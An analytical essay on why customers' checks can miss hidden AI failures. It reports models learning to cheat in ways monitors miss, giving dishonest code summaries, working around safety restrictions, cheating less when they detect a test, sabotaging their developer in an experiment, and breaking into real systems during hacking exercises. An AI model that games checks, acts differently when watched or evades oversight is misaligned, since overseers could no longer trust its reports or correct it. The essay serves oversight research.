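Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects can backfire by training a model to cheat in ways the monitor usually misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time and so averages 0.3 points. A cheat earns 1 point if it goes unnoticed and loses 1 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a crude cheat 90% of the time, that cheat averages −0.8. If it catches a subtle cheat only 10% of the time, that cheat averages 0.8, so training favors it over honest work. Because the monitor misses most subtle cheats, its reports would show that cheating had almost disappeared.

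Hu and colleagues tried a different remedy. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, their method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. This prevented cheating, including kinds that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. So far they have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

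Customers who leave a supplier when they notice a failure penalize it much as the monitor does. This penalty also reduces hidden failures if they have the same causes as visible ones, as when a more careful model makes fewer mistakes of every kind. But it may increase hidden failures if hiding them is easier for the supplier than preventing them. Cursor's Composer did something similar when it issued broken commands to avoid a bad score.

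Models sold mainly for coding have improved a lot on failures that programmers can find. Digital Applied (2026), drawing on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports a test of whether models describe their own code honestly. Fable 5's summaries were dishonest 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is a cheaper line of models, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the difference is very large.

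Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 is also "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, although a caveat about "wet blanket" responses suggests that the correction can go too far. We would expect these results if honesty about code carried over to honesty about people's ideas. But Anthropic has been testing for sycophancy since 2022, so its own work on the problem could explain the improvement without pressure from coding customers.

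The 4.6% is also a test result, and the model behaved less well in daily work. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the system card's account of Mythos 5's real work inside Anthropic covers 886 sessions and identifies six recurring patterns of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, presented guesses as facts, and worked around safety restrictions without asking why they were there. Anthropic has unusually expert users and a strong interest in reading these sessions closely, but a customer who receives a guess stated as a fact may use it without checking it.

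### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Consumer demand could also affect the assistants businesses get. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions with a correct answer.

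The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, from original error rates of 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worse conditions and not the average question.

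The increase in errors also depended on what users said. When a user mentioned feeling sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 5.2 points higher when the user expressed admiration for the assistant. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, warmth training raised the error rate by 11 points.

A business customer could easily miss these errors. On standard benchmarks of general knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. An insurance company that chose its assistant by benchmark scores could buy a warm model, put it in front of distressed claimants, and get far more errors than it expected. Every question had a right answer, so the insurer could have detected the problem with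 an answer key, but only if it had written its test questions in the voice of someone upset.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral). The retrained models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So if business customers push companies toward plainer answers, consumers probably won't become less well informed, although some would dislike the tone.

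Making warmth an optional setting, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's personalities, may reduce the errors it causes without eliminating them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing two models to be warm increased errors less, and less consistently, than training them to be warm. But when users also stated false beliefs, error rates still rose by as much as 14 percentage points in one model and 12 in the other.

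These models date from 2024, and the experiment trained them for warmth alone. A company that trained for warmth and accuracy together might avoid most of the damage. The experiment in Science that separated a warm tone from taking the user's side also suggests that an assistant can be warm without siding with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues' result is better evidence that warmth training can do hidden damage than that it has done so in today's assistants.

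### What a clean record can rule out

Because habits from one market may not carry over to another, customers have to rely partly on their own experience, from which they can learn little about rare failures. Suppose a company gives an assistant 10,000 tasks, checks all of them and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and each task is independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the company can rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean tasks.

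This assumes that the check detects every failure. If it detects only a share *c* of them, the limit is about 3/(*cn*), where *n* is the number of tasks.

| Share of failures the check registers | Highest failure rate that 10,000 clean tasks leave open |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 30% |
| None | No limit |

If a check can't detect a kind of failure, a million clean tasks are no better evidence that the failure is absent than ten. An average value of *c* can hide this blind spot. In METR's study of open-source code fixes, the tests caught most of the unacceptable work but almost none of the code that ran correctly but was badly written. The last row of the table applies to that kind of flaw, however good the average is.

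Even a true limit of 0.03% may not be reassuring if failures are expensive. If one failure would cost the company $10 million, a 0.03% failure rate means an expected loss of $3,000 per task. To bring the limit on expected loss below $1 per task, the company would need 30 million clean tasks.

A customer would also have to finish its checks before the model changed. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. A customer who checked 100 tasks a day could have checked about 8,400 tasks on the first version and 6,900 on the second before the next one arrived. The old record is still some evidence about the new model if the two are similar, but the customer has to trust that they are.

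Customers could rule out lower failure rates by pooling their records. A thousand companies that had each completed 10,000 tasks without a detected failure could together rule out a rate above about one in 3.3 million. Pooling would help a lot with rare failures, but not with failures that none of the companies could detect. It would also require companies to share information about their work, and many business customers have been trying to share less of it.

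A few tests in the right conditions can reveal more than a great many in the wrong ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

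Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. Customers shouldn't expect this rate, because AISI had turned off Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and given the model an unusual task. But a bank could have run Fable on its accounts for years without learning how the underlying model behaves in that situation.

### When the model knows more than its overseers

The gap between what customers check and what they need may grow as models improve. Customers reward suppliers for passing their checks, and a more capable model passes more of them. Where no check exists, customers' money gives the supplier no reason to get the answer right, and the model's behavior may depend on something else that training rewarded, such as sounding confident. For now, as Christiano granted, people can add a test once they see what went wrong. But if a model understands the work better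 than anyone overseeing it, it could pass every check customers run and still make mistakes that no one can detect.

A drug company might use such a model to choose which five of 50 research projects to fund. Within a few years it can see how those five turned out, but it never learns how the other 45 would have done. If the model is slightly biased toward projects whose early results will look good, the company could record a long run of successes while its best ideas went unfunded.

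This argument doesn't require the model to be malicious or to want anything. Its weak point is the inference that the model will get something wrong because nothing rewards getting it right. A person who learns to be careful with accounts is often careful with letters too, and the improvement in coding summaries suggests that care may carry over in a similar way in models. It is hard to dispute the conclusion that customers couldn't tell whether it had.

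The argument becomes stronger if models can recognize when someone is checking. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, a researcher who tests models for cheating, describes a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but the rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

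peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days, and the added line may also have worked as a hint about how to behave. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the line, so some of its improvement may be real. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. It is hard to tell how much of such an improvement would remain if the models thought nobody was testing them.

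An automated grader marked several of Fable 5.2's answers as cheating, but the model's explanations were so reasonable that peralice assumed the grader had a bug. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. Peralice, whose job was to look for cheating, nearly accepted the explanation, and an ordinary customer would have had no automated grader to flag the answers.

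Anthropic's own measurements also show that its models increasingly notice tests. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, tools that read the model's internal workings linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says very little about what this awareness changes. An auditor needs to know whether a model that suspects a test behaves better than usual or treats the situation as a game in which nothing is real.

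A model can also behave well for customers and badly elsewhere. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog trained three versions of a model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. The models did this when Anthropic's staff used them but generally not otherwise. No company would sell such a model on purpose, but the experiment shows that a good record with customers does not rule out serious misconduct inside the company.

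### Later discovery, auditors and paid assurance

Optimists can reply that hidden failures tend to come out eventually, as when a bridge built on bad calculations cracks, and that a supplier who expects this has a reason to be careful now. METR reasoned similarly in its review of Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misconduct was very low, but said its confidence depended partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

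Later events showed how slow discovery can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One case, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. This incident doesn't contradict METR's remark, which was about public use, but a reviewer in February could not have taken it into account.

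Even then, people disagreed about the cause. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Nathan Calvin's criticisms, including that Anthropic later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better. The people harmed were also outsiders with no Anthropic contract to cancel.

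Specialist auditors offer a better defense than waiting for customers to report failures. In 43 runs, AISI found what customers hadn't reported. Anthropic came across the January incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR, after its own first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, which were more than any team of people could have read. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

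Using one model to check another is less reliable if both tend to miss the same problems. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of incidents. Only 1% get past both if their mistakes are independent, but nearly 10% may if the second reviewer is a copy of the first. Monitoring also depends on what information is available. Digital Applied reports a test of Fable 5 in which a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught every sabotage attempt, but missed 9.2% of attempts when the model stopped writing its reasoning down.

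Auditors don't always agree on what they have found, either. When AISI and Anthropic re-examined the incident, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models had realized they were being tested. A customer asking whether the problem is fixed would get a different answer from each.

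Buyers might also pay for assurance, much as lenders want audited accounts. A laboratory that could show its models had no hidden faults ought to be able to charge more for them. Some companies do allow outside assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, assessing the AI agents they use internally.

Clear cases of customers paying for protection against failures they cannot see are hard to find, and Amodei's defense of Anthropic suggests that they mostly don't. In his reply to Calvin, he listed steps that had been "very costly to us commercially" but had strong safety benefits, including strict safeguards against the misuse of biology. Those steps would not have been so costly if buyers had paid extra for them. They might pay off later through Anthropic's reputation, but he presented them as sacrifices.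 The assurance that business customers won in 2026 concerned the confidentiality of their own data. A bank has much more interest in that than in whether the model might attack a stranger's server.

Buyers would also have trouble judging the assurance they paid for. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had wide access to the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. The conclusions may be sound, but readers cannot check most of that evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

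### Why METR called the risk low

Customers have the least influence over the failures that Anthropic considers most dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models is unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. The report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, when only its staff could use the most capable one, Model 2. According to Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. If a model did that work badly on purpose, Anthropic would be the first to suffer, so the company has a strong motive to look for sabotage, though that doesn't guarantee anyone would find it.

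*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), done for METR in October, examined Anthropic's case that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that nobody intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training for good behavior.

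They also judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

By then thousands of companies were paying Anthropic large sums for its models. Few companies could have pointed to more commercial success as evidence that their models had no hidden faults, but that success wasn't enough to persuade Jurkovic and colleagues that Anthropic's models were well aligned.

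METR calls its review relatively lightweight and worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR says its conclusions didn't change. The review concerns catastrophes and doesn't estimate how often Claude gives a consultant bad advice that nobody notices, so it can't show that such everyday failures are common.

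The ratings have become somewhat less reassuring during 2026. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low. By September, after disclosing the hacking incidents, it rated the risk from Fable 5.1 as low in that model's *System Card* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate danger, that of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

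A judgment that depends on limited capability also goes out of date faster than one that depends on good safeguards. METR's October review covers the models Anthropic had in July. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 afterwards, and sells each as an improvement on the last.
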